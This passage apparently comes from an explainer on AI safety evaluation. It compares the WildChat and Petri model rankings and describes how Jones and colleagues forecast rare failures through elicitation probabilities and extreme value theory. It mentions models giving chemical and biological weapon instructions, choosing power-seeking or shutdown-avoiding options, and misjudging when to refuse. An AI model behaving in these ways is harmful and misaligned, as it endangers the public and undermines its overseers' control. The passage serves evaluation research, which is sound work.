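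Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely, which also governs what a model does in high-stakes situations. If so, everyday conversations contain information about rare and serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as hallucination, poor judgement about when to refuse, or sloppy instruction-following. In that case, both tests measure much the same general quality, and their agreement is little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models only by their most serious failures in Petri would help to decide, if there are enough of those failures to count.

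Release dates may also contribute to the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and two tests on which newer models do better will rank a mix of old and new models in a similar order. Another possible weakness is that the judge is an OpenAI model and may favour replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

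Even so, this is strong evidence that a ranking from constructed inputs can hold on real conversations, because a correlation that high among 11 models is almost impossible by luck. But it applies to a broad score. Petri's scenarios mix many difficulties, so they aren't single-cause tests, and narrower rankings have transferred less well. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five OpenAI models on one kind of failure at a time, the rankings matched much less closely, and the ten bias tests described earlier barely agreed. Part of the reason may be that those models were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

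### Failures too rare for the sample

Like any random sample, a simulation usually misses very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Stratified sampling is one way to reach rarer failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from queries on which the model hasn't yet failed.

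A model's replies to the same query vary, so every query has some probability, however small, of producing the failure. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both drew a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without generating a billion replies.

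The highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. This invented example follows the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume:

| How unusual the query is | Its chance of producing the failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Measured on 1,000 queries |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured on 1,000 queries |
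| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵) | Forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent halves. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but a million queries of the same kind would very probably produce at least one.

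To fit such a pattern to real data, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that for large n

**score of the worst query in n ≈ α + β × ln n**

and estimate α and β from the ten highest scores in the test set. In the example, β is about 0.30. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

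### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had another model write 100,000 requests about how to make each one. They used random sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

With 900 test requests, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were also too low, the more dangerous kind of error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

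These results concern the chance that a model produces one exact sentence, but it can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each request and counted every reply that contained a key term. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. The probabilities in that experiment had to be large enough to measure by sampling, which probably made them easier to predict.

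The method also worked moderately well for requests not designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model an ordinary role, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They used test sets in which the model never chose that option to forecast how many of the roles would lead it to do so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

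These forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same population as the later ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same population by design and changed only the number of queries. In real use, the queries change as attackers adapt to the model's answers and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas a popular system may handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive.

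The straight-line forecast may also fail if the worst queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose two causes of failure have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but only one query in a million contains both. A test set of 1,000 will probably contain no such query, so its ten highest scores will come from queries with one cause or neither, and a line through those scores won't predict the much higher scores of queries with both. Researchers can check for this by writing queries that contain both causes and calculating their elicitation probabilities.
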